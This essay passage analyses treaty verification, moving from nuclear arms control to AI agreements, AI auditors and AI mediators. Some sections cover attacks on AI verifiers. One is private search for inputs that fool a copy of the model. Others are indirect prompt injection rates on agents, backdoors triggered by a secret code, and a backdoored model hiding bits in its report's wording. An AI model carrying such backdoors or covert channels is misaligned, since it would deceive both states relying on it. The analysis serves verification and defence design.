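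The second check in the table works so well only because it is independent of the first. In 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT). Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing at the time, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) that the six agencies involved had split three to three. American analysts were inferring the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, which travel more efficiently from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than from the American one in Nevada. Their correction for this difference was much too small.

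The size of this effect follows from formulas that the National Research Council gives for the two regions:

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log(yield in kilotons)

Nevada: magnitude = 4.05 + 0.75 log(yield in kilotons)

A lawful 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst using the uncorrected Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 510 kilotons. More seismic readings would have produced the same error. Only measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988 changed the political judgment, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister also blames politics, arguing that the charge relieved pressure on the United States to join a complete test ban.

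### Inspection games

The detection probability depends partly on where the inspectors look and whether the inspected state can predict their choice. The thresholds so far leave this out by treating the probability as a fixed property of the verifier. *Inspection Games in Arms Control* (Avenhaus et al., 1996) surveys the mathematics of this problem. In an inspection game, the inspector decides when or where to inspect, the other side decides whether and how to cheat, and each takes the other's likely choice into account.

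Suppose a state has 90 sites, one of which is in violation, and inspectors can visit 18 a year. If the state can guess their schedule, it can put the violation at a site they will not visit, and they will have no chance of detecting it. If they choose sites at random, they have a 20% chance of visiting the right one that year. If they recognise 90% of the violations at sites they visit, their chance of detecting this one is 18%. Recognising every violation would raise that to only 20%, while doubling the number of visits would raise it to 36%.

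An AI verifier cheap enough to run at all 90 sites would do much better than 18 inspection visits a year, even if it recognised only 80% of violations. So where inspections are scarce, coverage may matter more than accuracy, though more checks also produce more false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 18 visits a year would produce about one false alarm every five or six years, while daily checks at 90 sites would produce more than 300 a year.

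A simple game also shows why a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating. Suppose that an inspection costs *e* and always catches a violation in time to prevent the loss *V*. If the inspector were certain of compliance, it would not inspect, and the other side could then cheat safely. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the inspector inspects with probability *G*/(*G* + *S*) and the other side cheats with probability *e*/*V*. If *e* is 1 and *V* is 100, it cheats 1% of the time. Increasing the penalty *S* makes the inspector inspect less often but doesn't change the rate of cheating.

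The result changes if the inspector can publicly commit to inspecting slightly more often than *G*/(*G* + *S*). The other side then does better to comply, even though it cannot predict any particular inspection. Treaty drafters therefore have a reason to guarantee an inspectorate's budget and access in advance. If the inspector can cut inspections to save money after a few years without detecting a violation, the other side may start to cheat.

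### Detection in time to respond

American officials have generally used a standard based on time and military consequences, without naming a percentage. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification was effective if it could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". He was testifying on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. In 1992, according to Hafemeister, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk.

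This standard lets a verifier miss small violations and take some time to find large ones. It also leaves much to judgment. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) describes the final evaluation of compliance as essentially political. Monitoring systems collect data and analysts interpret them, but political leaders decide whether ambiguous activity is a violation and whether the risk is acceptable.

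The time allowed makes a large difference to the accuracy a verifier needs. Suppose that a violation takes *T* months to give the violator an important advantage and that the other side needs *R* months to respond. The verifier then has *T* − *R* months to find it. If each monthly check has an independent chance *m* of success, the probability of detection in time is

*d* = 1 − (1 − *m*)^(*T* − *R*)

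If a violation takes 24 months to produce an advantage and the other side needs 12 months to respond, monthly checks that each have a 20% chance of catching the violation have a 93% chance of detecting it in time. If the advantage appears after 15 months, that chance falls to 49%, and each check would need a 59% chance of catching the violation to bring it back to 93%. If the advantage appears sooner than the other side can respond, no verifier can meet Nitze's standard.

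The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, uses similar reasoning to decide how often to check nuclear material. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent reactor fuel. For low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, the estimate is three to twelve months.

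### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA also sets explicit detection probabilities. When inspectors check a sample of items, they commonly plan for a 20% (low), 50% (medium) or 90% (high) chance of finding a diversion. By the deterrence formula, a 20% chance is enough to deter a diversion if the penalty is at least four times the gain, and a 50% chance is enough if the penalty at least equals the gain.

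To choose the number of items, inspectors use the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

where *N* is the number of items in the group, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of items that a state would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms. If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms each, a state would have to empty at least four, so *D* is 4. Inspectors would have to check six containers for a 20% chance of detection, 16 for a 50% chance and 44 for a 90% chance. A 99% chance would require 69.

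These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a container that is missing material. If their measurements sometimes fail, the true detection probability is lower. When they find a discrepancy, they can draw a follow-up sample.

A plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid can never account for all of it exactly, so inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy is suspicious. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability of its statistical tests low, at around 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms makes inspectors more likely to miss a real diversion. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%. If such a plant handles 800 kilograms between two inventories, the uncertainty is about 8 kilograms, which is the IAEA's "significant quantity"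 of plutonium.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 1% false-alarm rate means ignoring any apparent loss smaller than about 18.6 kilograms. The test would then detect the theft of 8 kilograms only 9% of the time. Accepting a 5% false-alarm rate would raise that to 26%. Repeating the measurements would reduce random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument. The agency therefore also uses seals, cameras and other methods that do not depend on material accounting.

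### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, but no monitoring system can detect them all. The National Research Council uses "detection threshold" to mean the yield at which a network has a 90% chance of detecting an explosion at enough stations to locate it. Its main estimates for Asia, Europe and North Africa are based only on the treaty's primary seismic stations as they stood in 2007.

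| Yield where seismic waves travel well | Yield where they travel poorly | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 kilotons | 0.22 kilotons | 90% |
| 0.035 kilotons | 0.09 kilotons | 10% |

The bottom row is the relevant one for a state that wants to avoid detection. To reduce its chance of being detected from 90% to 10%, the state would have to cut the yield by a factor of about two and a half. It could also try to muffle the explosion in a large underground cavity, but the National Research Council concluded that in well-monitored regions it would still have to keep the yield below one kiloton to hold the chance of detection to 10%.

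The committee judged that the United States could tolerate the tests that might go undetected. Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to gain confidence in a strategic weapon outside their previous experience, and the United States would probably detect those. A country with enough fissile material could build a simple bomb without testing it, so a test ban would not prevent that threat. In the terms used above, the committee thought the extra loss *V* from a missed small test was low.

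False alarms could be a larger problem because earthquakes are so common. Seismologists document more than 600 a day, or about 220,000 a year. If they mistook one in a thousand for a nuclear explosion, they would raise about 220 false alarms a year. Other sources, such as reactors making medical isotopes, also cause a few readings a year on the network's radiation detectors in the category most consistent with a nuclear explosion.

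Analysts can dismiss most of these events without visiting anyone's territory. An event more than about ten kilometres underground is unlikely to be an explosion, and earthquakes and explosions produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Different sources of radiation leave different proportions of isotopes. Once the treaty is in force, a member that still has doubts about an event can request an on-site inspection. The National Research Council thinks an inspection would be very likely to find evidence of an explosion larger than about 0.1 kilotons if the inspectors knew roughly where to look and nobody obstructed them.

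### Treaties with moderate detection

The historical record suggests that a treaty verifier does not have to be nearly perfect. *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that verification deterred militarily significant violations and that the demands on it were "not great". Both sides were already so heavily armed that a state would have had to cheat on a large scale to gain much. According to the study, verification did not deter small violations or self-serving readings of ambiguous rules.

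US officials accepted a lower *d* for the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, because they believed that *q* was low. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned that American intelligence would have "less than high confidence" in monitoring some of the treaty's limits, including those on mobile missiles in storage and on the number of warheads that some missiles carried. Officials still called the treaty effectively verifiable, largely because they thought Russia was neither able nor inclined to cheat.

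The INF Treaty survived even a serious omission. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The treaty was more than two years old before the United States learned of them in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. Hafemeister compares such lapses with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union did eliminate, which could have carried 3,154 warheads. The US government called the transfer a probable violation but concluded that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

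Signed treaties are a biased sample because they leave out agreements that failed over verification, such as the comprehensive test ban that uncertainty about underground tests helped to block in 1963. But they show that rivals can accept imperfect verification when a missed violation would do limited damage. On that evidence, detection probabilities between 20% and 90% have often been good enough.

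### When a breach pays off quickly

A breach of an AI agreement could do more damage and do it faster. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state which limits its own AI while a rival cheats could be at a strategic disadvantage. If the rival's secret system gave it a decisive lead, both *G* and *V* would be very large. *S* might also shrink, because the other states might no longer be able to punish the violator. The deterrence threshold would be 50% if the gain equaled the penalty, and 99% if the gain were 99 times the penalty.

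Verifiers would also have less time to find the breach. Governments have often taken years to settle accusations of cheating, as they did with the 1987 charge about nuclear tests. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) recounts that on-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, that the United States became aware of a Russian violation after 2010, and that it withdrew only in 2019. A response that slow would come too late if an AI system gave its owner a lasting advantage within a year.

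An AI breach may not benefit the violator so quickly. Baker and colleagues concentrate on rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and a verifier would have many chances to notice a project of that size. Better algorithms could reduce those chances by letting a violator use fewer chips or finish sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a state could spread a large training run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They also expect it would be hard to tell what the chips were doing if the state was trying to hide it (the next section covers deception).

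The case for near-perfect verification is therefore strong for a ban on AI systems that could quickly give their owner a decisive advantage. It is much weaker for an agreement to test models before release, because one missed violation would probably do limited harm and the verifier would have another chance to catch a violation with the next model.

States could gain time by agreeing in advance how they would respond to a violation. But if they had to respond within days, they might have no time for a second inspection, and the first check would have to be much more accurate. In the earlier example, where one site in a thousand violates the treaty, a verifier that needed nine in ten of its alarms to be right after a single check could falsely accuse at most about one compliant site in 9,500.

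## Deception, auditing and trust by both sides

A verifier's average error rate measures its performance on a typical mix of cases, but a state that wants to cheat will look for cases the verifier gets wrong and disguise its violation as one of them. The relevant measure is therefore the probability of detecting the best disguise the state can find, which may be far below the average detection probability.

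### Searching for the verifier's mistakes

Suppose a verifier catches 99% of disguised violations, and a state can invent many disguises that each have an independent 1% chance of fooling it. If the state has to try its first disguise on the real verifier, it will almost certainly get caught. But if it has its own copy of the verifier, it can test disguises in private until one works.

| Disguises tested in private | Chance of finding one that works |
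|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

The arithmetic is the same as for an intrusion tool that works once in a hundred attempts, except that nobody notices the failures. A state that found no working disguise could comply, so the verifier might never catch it cheating. Cutting the miss rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would only raise the number of tests the state must run tenfold, from about 300 to 3,000, which may take a computer very little time.

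Testing disguises privately is easy when the verifier examines files, such as logs, accounts or photographs, because software can produce thousands of variants. It is much harder when the disguise is physical, since a state can't build 300 secret data centres to see which one escapes notice. The disguises may also all fail together if the verifier recognises the approach they share.

Keeping the verifier secret would prevent this kind of search, but then the host (the state under inspection) would have to let an unknown program read its secrets. Alternatively, the parties could agree on several models and run two of them on everything the host submits. If each model misses 1% of disguises independently of the other, the host would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding a disguise that fools both. Models trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes, so the host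 could need far fewer tests.

### Points of attack

A state can interfere at any point between an activity and the verifier's report, including by falsifying the data. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe this worry at the 1958 Geneva talks on policing a nuclear test ban. The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the ground up at every distant station, while an earthquake pulls it down at some of them. Western experts pointed out that switching a few wires at a station would reverse the reading. A host would have needed to tamper with only a few stations, because a few downward readings would suggest an earthquake. Even a perfect analyst, human or AI, would have reached the wrong conclusion from those records.

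Leaving records out may be easier than faking them. An auditor can notice a gap only if other evidence points to the missing material, such as an electricity bill that is too large for the declared number of chips. Forethought suggests that developers build a system to distinguish real sets of records from counterfeit ones, and measure how often it succeeds. The counterfeits may improve too, because an institution could use AI to manipulate the data it hands over.

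A state can also mislead a model with inputs made to look genuine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, found that attacks on AI models' safeguards were succeeding less often than before but still at a relatively high rate. Attackers had kept finding new ways around the best models' safeguards, and one project had collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

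An AI inspector would be especially exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which material the model reads contains instructions meant to redirect it. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, such attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of AI agents' runs, or 15.4% by a stricter measure. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. All three are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the strongest current models may be more resistant. However, a state with months to prepare against one known model could probably devise more effective attacks than a standard set. Even at a 20% success rate, ten independent attempts would give it an 89% chance of at least one success.

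Someone may have hidden a backdoor in the model, meaning behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal. If an American company trained the inspector, China might suspect a backdoor that favours the United States, and the American government would have the same worry about a Chinese model. Whoever controls the computer might also swap the model for another or change its answers.

### What each side has to know

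The host also has reasons to be suspicious. SIPRI's 1980s study *The technology of verification* notes that arms control uses exactly the same instruments as military and political intelligence. According to SIPRI, the United States thought in the early Cold War that promises to disarm were empty without adequate control, while the Soviet Union saw verification without disarmament as little better than espionage.

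An instrument has joint trust only if the inspector has grounds to believe that its results are accurate and the host has grounds to believe that it reveals nothing beyond what they agreed. These requirements conflict, because a host that controls the instrument can fake its results, and an inspector that controls it can use it to spy. The host may also get many tries at finding a disguise that fools the instrument, and the inspector may get many tries at finding a leak.

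One early answer, worked out by experts at Geneva in 1958, was to divide control of the flights that would collect radioactive debris from the air. The aircraft would belong to the country they flew over, which would know the route in advance, and representatives of all the treaty's members would be on board. The host could keep the flight away from secret sites, and the other members could watch the crew take the samples.

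### Sealed seismic stations

Underground tests were harder to police because the instruments had to stay in place for years. In late 1962 the Soviet Union offered to accept three "black boxes" on its territory. The Federation of American Scientists described the plan in March 1963 as unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment in seismic areas. The seal would give the inspecting side some assurance that nobody had switched the wires. The host would not have to accept foreign staff living at the stations, and the equipment would record little except ground movement.

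The boxes partly solved the problem of trust but not the scientific problem, because even reliable data could come from an event that nobody knew how to interpret. In December 1962 a British minister told Parliament that unmanned stations could help to detect seismic events and, in the right places, to identify some of them (Hansard, 1962). They could not identify all of them, so some on-site inspections would still be necessary.

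Better instruments might still have reduced the number of inspections. The Federation of American Scientists mentions reports that the United States might ask for fewer if the other parts of the system were "foolproof". The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* says the United States first asked for ten or twelve inspections a year, and the talks later stalled over the gap between seven and three.

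Seismology later made part of this dispute unnecessary. Richards and Zavales report that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, without the global network the negotiators had discussed. An instrument outside the host's territory does not need joint trust, because the host cannot tamper with it and does not have to let it in. Satellites can similarly find large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips are computing.

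### Data that the host can read but not forge

A seal protects a sensor's equipment but not its messages. If the sensor encrypts its readings, the host cannot tell whether the messages also contain stolen secrets. If it sends the readings unprotected, the host can replace them. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how to let the host read every message but not forge one. Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, as part of efforts to monitor a test ban. A simple version of the method has four steps.

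1. The inspecting country gives its sensor a secret encryption key and gives the host the matching key for decryption.
2. The sensor adds an agreed pattern to each reading, such as 16 zeros after a 48-bit number, and encrypts the result.
3. The host decrypts the message, checks that it contains only the reading it expected, and forwards the encrypted version.
4. The inspecting country decrypts the message and accepts it only if the pattern is there.

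The host has no encryption key, so the best it can do is guess. Of the 2^64 possible encrypted messages, 2^48 decrypt to something with the right pattern, so each guess has a 1 in 2^16 (65,536) chance of succeeding. Each extra bit in the pattern halves that chance.

This protects the inspecting country from the host, but the inspecting country could use its own secret key to forge evidence of a violation. Simmons's later paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, describes a solution in which the data pass through two or more authentication channels in a row, each controlled by a different party. Nobody can produce an undetectable forgery unless all the parties collude, and each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. Outsiders can also check the evidence, which matters when one government accuses another.

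The paper called this a complete technical solution to the problem of trustworthy data, but it assumed that a working sensor already existed and that cheating could happen only after the sensor had recorded its data. If a host fools the sensor, it will sign the false reading just as it would a true one.

### The hidden channel

Simmons also found that the host's own check could fail. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to an American plan of 1978. The United States wanted to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that it could verify and that the United States could not forge.

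The signatures could carry secret information. Suppose two different encrypted messages both decrypt to the same reading. The host decrypts either one and finds nothing wrong, but the sensor can send the first to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. Someone who knows the arrangement learns one extra bit from each message. Ten such bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify a single silo.

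In Simmons's original version, hiding bits weakened protection against forgery. Hiding ten bits in the 16-bit pattern would leave six to guard against forgery, so a forger's guess would have a 1 in 64 chance of succeeding. Some digital signatures avoid this tradeoff because they have enough spare room to hide as much information as the open message contains. Detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the signature system.

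The United States never used the missile-counting plan. According to *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to the plan's cost, not the flaw. Cryptographers later designed systems that provably had no hidden channel of this kind. The host's original check was reasonable, but it could have missed a leak even though the host decrypted every message and read all of it.

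### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

The problem is most acute for warheads, because the measurements that would identify one also reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that measures the object, analyses the data internally and displays only the answer, such as a green light for a warhead and a red light for anything else. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments, which would check for a few agreed attributes, such as whether a container held more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium.

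The inspector may fear that the host has built a box that always shows green, and the host may fear that an inspector's box stores the measurements. One remedy is for the host to supply many identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to dismantle. The used box stays with the host. Suppose there are ten boxes, and the inspector uses one and dismantles five. If the host has altered one box, there is a 10% chance that the inspector uses it. Altering two lowers the host's chance of cheating undetected to about 9%, because the inspector may dismantle the other altered box, and altering three lowers it to 5%.

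In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that a submitted warhead matches a reference warhead, which the inspector might have picked at random from a deployed missile.

The inspector sends neutrons through each object onto an array of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts to bring the expected total for a real warhead to about 1,000. If a real warhead lets about 300 neutrons through to one detector, the host loads that detector with about 700 counts. A real warhead therefore produces a blank picture. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to that detector, the total is about 1,150 and the inspector sees a difference.

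The random noise reveals nothing either. If both the preloaded counts and the neutron counts follow Poisson distributions, the usual pattern for random counts, then

Poisson(1,000 − *x*) + Poisson(*x*) = Poisson(1,000)

and the total has the same distribution whatever the secret number *x* is.

The host might try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors for the real warhead and another for the fake. To prevent this, the inspector waits until the host has loaded the detectors, then decides at random which set to use on which object. A host who cheats has a 50% chance of getting caught each round, and a 97% chance over five rounds.

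This method is very strong because it tests only whether two objects are the same. The inspector has to establish separately that the reference warhead is real. An AI inspector would be more useful for questions that no simple comparison can answer, such as whether a laboratory's research breaks a treaty, but the parties would then have to trust its judgement.

### An AI model as the sealed box

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as a trusted intermediary. The parties first agree on the model, its instructions, the kinds of data it may receive and the answers it may give. Each party then supplies its private data, and the model releases only a permitted answer.

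In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. An AI model reads the company's code and can access its database, but it can answer only "YES" or "NO". If the answer is "YES", both sides are told. A treaty verifier could work much the same way, with a state's computing records in place of the company's code.

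The proposal assumes that the model keeps no memory of what it reads, is capable of the task, is fair to both sides, and has no known backdoors. It also assumes that the parties can check how information enters and leaves, and can verify that the agreed model and instructions are the ones in use. Shumailov and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the model is built permanently into a chip. The parties could X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, place it inside a cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off to erase its memory.

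An AI inspector whose memory is erased has an advantage over human inspectors, who cannot forget what they have seen. Forethought suggests that new treaties might become possible with tools such as AI arms inspectors that a state could trust not to leak information. But erasing everything would make it hard to settle a dispute about the inspector's verdict. The host could keep the original data while both sides kept a digital fingerprint of it, so that they could later run another agreed model on the same files.

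Limiting the model to "YES" or "NO" restricts what the inspector can learn from one question, but not from many. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one silo among 1,000. The host therefore has to control the number and subject of the inspector's questions. Fixing the instructions in advance does this, but makes it harder to follow up a suspicion.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, partly because ordinary language is imprecise. The word "unsafely" in the regulator's question, for example, has no exact mathematical definition. They also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a simple puzzle about colouring graphs. It was right only 35% of the time, although it more often wrote a correct program to do the check. Current models are far better, but the second result suggests that when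 the parties can define a question exactly, the AI could write a program to answer it and both sides could inspect that program instead of having to trust the AI.

### A working prototype

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version of this idea that runs small language models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. The signed message includes a new random number from the person checking, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer.

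The models could reveal secrets in their answers even with the protected hardware. Under manipulative questioning, the undefended models leaked private information in about half to all of the attempts. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and added a monitor that checked each answer and had it rewritten if necessary. These defences reduced leakage to between 0 and 5%.

That is a large improvement, but rival states might ask many questions, and an inspector gains from repeated tries just as an attacker does. If each question had an independent 1% chance of exposing a secret, a hundred questions would have a 63% chance of exposing at least one.

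Proving which model ran added less than 0.2% to the computing time. Getting good answers was much harder. The protected models scored between 0.62 and 0.80 out of 1 on a reading-comprehension test. Larger models would do better, but the signature would look equally valid whether the answer was right or wrong.

The prototype also assumes that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, but China may be unwilling to trust an American company on a matter of national security. Duddu and He also leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's timing or power use. Like Harack, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, but they think more physical access, such as inspections of data centres, could often make up for missing technology. Another approach is to re-run some of a state's declared computations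 in a data centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart expect such a data centre to be hard to build.

### The confidential auditor

Forethought's confidential auditor would have more freedom than a model that can only output "YES" or "NO", because it could follow leads and write a report. In a more ambitious version, robots might visit the host's offices and interview its employees.

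Forethought's judgement that the really useful versions may need very high reliability probably applies to at least three of the auditor's abilities, which are noticing manipulated evidence, keeping secrets under pressure from the inspecting side, and treating both parties fairly. Doing one of these very well would not make up for failing at another, because an auditor that keeps every secret is still no use to the inspector if the host can fool it. The acceptable error rates depend on the agreement, as with any treaty verifier, but the parties would have to measure the auditor's actual error rates under deliberate attack.

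A written report also brings back Simmons's hidden channel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes text watermarks, which are slight biases in word choice that mark a text as an AI model's work. A model with a suitable backdoor could use similar biases to pass secrets to whoever trained it. If each of ten sentences had two equally natural wordings, a written report could carry ten hidden bits, which is again enough to identify one silo. The host could read every word and find nothing objectionable. Restricting the report to a standard form would remove most of the room for hidden messages, but also much of the explanation that might persuade the host to accept an unwelcome finding.

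Forethought suggests starting with uses where a mistake would do less harm. An auditor might check a company's finances for an investor without disclosing the accounts, or show that a product was ethically sourced without naming the suppliers. The parties in these cases can usually go to court and rarely have an intelligence agency helping them, so success would be only limited evidence that the auditor could withstand a rival state.

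### What a model audit can establish

Scher and Thiergart divide evaluating another country's model into three problems: confirming that it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation informative. Progress on these problems varies widely, including when the model being evaluated is the verifier itself.

| Question | Available evidence | Strength today |
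|---|---|---|
| Is this the agreed model? | Both sides compare digital fingerprints of the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves | Very strong if both have the agreed file |
| Did this model and code produce the answer? | A signature from protected hardware, or a repeat run on a trusted computer | Strong against ordinary attackers, doubtful against a major state |
| Were the data genuine and complete? | Signed sensor readings and comparison with independent sources | Varies, and weak for records that only the host controls |
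| Is the model impartial and free of backdoors? | Behavioural tests and study of the model's internal workings | Weak |

Hidden bias is hard to detect because a biased model can behave perfectly in every test. Suppose a model approves anything containing one particular 64-bit code. There are about 18 billion billion such codes, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would almost certainly never find the code by testing, however many ordinary cases they tested.

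Inspectors without the code might still find such a backdoor by examining the model's internal workings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early successes in using these methods to identify harmful behaviour, but says the methods are not yet common or known to be competitive with other kinds of evaluation. Mathematical proofs of safety do not currently scale to large models, and researchers have not tested them against many kinds of adversary. Even with every number in a neural network, the parties may not know how it will judge a new case, whereas an inspector can usually see how a radiation detector works by taking it apart.

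Opening the model to inspection also makes it easier to attack. Shumailov and colleagues note that full checking in protected hardware effectively requires an open model and open software, but that an open model lets adversaries prepare misleading inputs in private (the search for disguises in the table at the start of the section). An open model may also be less capable. If open models lag as far behind closed ones in verification as they do in hacking, a treaty that required an open model would have to use a verifier about six months out of date. The parties could avoid this lag by sharing a closed model only with each other, but its developer might refuse to give its best model to a rival state.

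Simmons's principle that each party should need to trust only its own part is hard to apply to judgement. Two governments could each supply a model and run both on the same protected computer. Forged data would fail one side's authentication check, but if the models disagreed about whether a research project broke the rules, neither government would have an obvious reason to accept the answer from the other's model. They could agree that any disagreement leads to a human inspection, but a government could then train its model to disagree whenever it wanted an inspection.

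Developing the instruments together may help more. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, recommends turning broad goals into specific claims that the parties can check. It also discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Engineers who have helped to design an instrument have more reason to trust it, though joint work on a neural network would not by itself rule out a backdoor.

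The parties can partly protect themselves against a biased model by requiring it to support every accusation with evidence that people can examine. This would expose a model that invented violations. It would help much less against a model that favoured the host, because that model would only have to overlook the evidence and report no violations.

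## AI as negotiator, mediator and arbitrator

An AI mediator can be much less reliable than a treaty verifier if the parties can reject its mistakes. Like an attacker, it can fail often and still be useful. Suppose it drafts terms for a ceasefire and only one draft in ten is acceptable to both sides. If the drafts are independent, it has an 88% chance of producing at least one acceptable draft in 20 tries, and the parties lose only the time they spend reading the bad ones.

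However, the parties have to recognise a bad draft, which is harder than noticing that a break-in has failed. Suppose another 2% of drafts look acceptable but contain a flaw that one side would miss, such as a definition that exempts the other side's main weapons. Asking for more drafts makes the parties more likely to reach an agreement, but any draft they accept still has a one in six chance (2/12) of containing such a flaw.

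If a broker can commit the parties to a deal, they cannot discard its failures. The break-even rule for attackers then applies to the broker's user, so an AI delegate that can sign must be very reliable if a bad deal would hurt its user much more than a good one would help. A government that could negotiate well by itself should demand even higher reliability.

The table ranks the roles by how easily somebody can catch an error before it does harm.

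| Role | Who can catch an error in time? | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that proposes terms | All the parties, when they read the draft | Low, if they can see the flaws |
| Delegate that needs approval | The person or government it represents | Low to moderate |
| Arbitrator that drafts a ruling for a human | The human arbitrator | Moderate, depending on how careful the review is |
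| Delegate that can commit its principal | Nobody, unless automatic limits block the deal | High when a bad deal is costly |
| Arbitrator whose ruling binds | Nobody, though an appeal may reverse it later | High when the stakes are high |
| Mediator that holds secrets | Nobody, and no appeal can undo a leak | Very high when a leak is costly |

One system can have several of these roles. A mediator that receives each side's lowest acceptable offer can write many poor drafts without much harm, but leaking one of those offers even once could ruin that side's bargaining position.

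### The Habermas Machine

The best-known evidence on AI mediation comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion in private, and one language model turned the opinions into many candidate statements for the whole group. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used those predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. The participants then voted on the statements, criticised the winner and voted again on revised versions.

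The researchers compared the machine with people by making one member of each of 75 six-person groups the mediator. These human mediators were not professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. A mediator that loses 44% of comparisons would be a poor choice if its first draft were final, but the loss rate matters much less when the group can see several drafts and ask for changes.

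In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. The researchers ran another experiment with 245 people to test whether participants liked the later version only because they had put more work into it. Some of the revised statements in this experiment came from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. The groups ranked the statements that took account of their criticisms higher.

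Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute the high endorsement of the machine's statements mainly to the simulated election it used to choose among its own attempts. They also report that, after reading the criticisms, the machine tended to give minority views more weight than their numbers justified. Participants can easily judge whether they agree with a statement, but not as easily whether it represents everyone else fairly, because the opinions are private.

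The participants also had little reason to lie, because nothing they wanted depended on the result. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues say that fair use of the system requires good faith. Acceptance may be another obstacle. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, notes that some groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation, even if it would improve the discussion.

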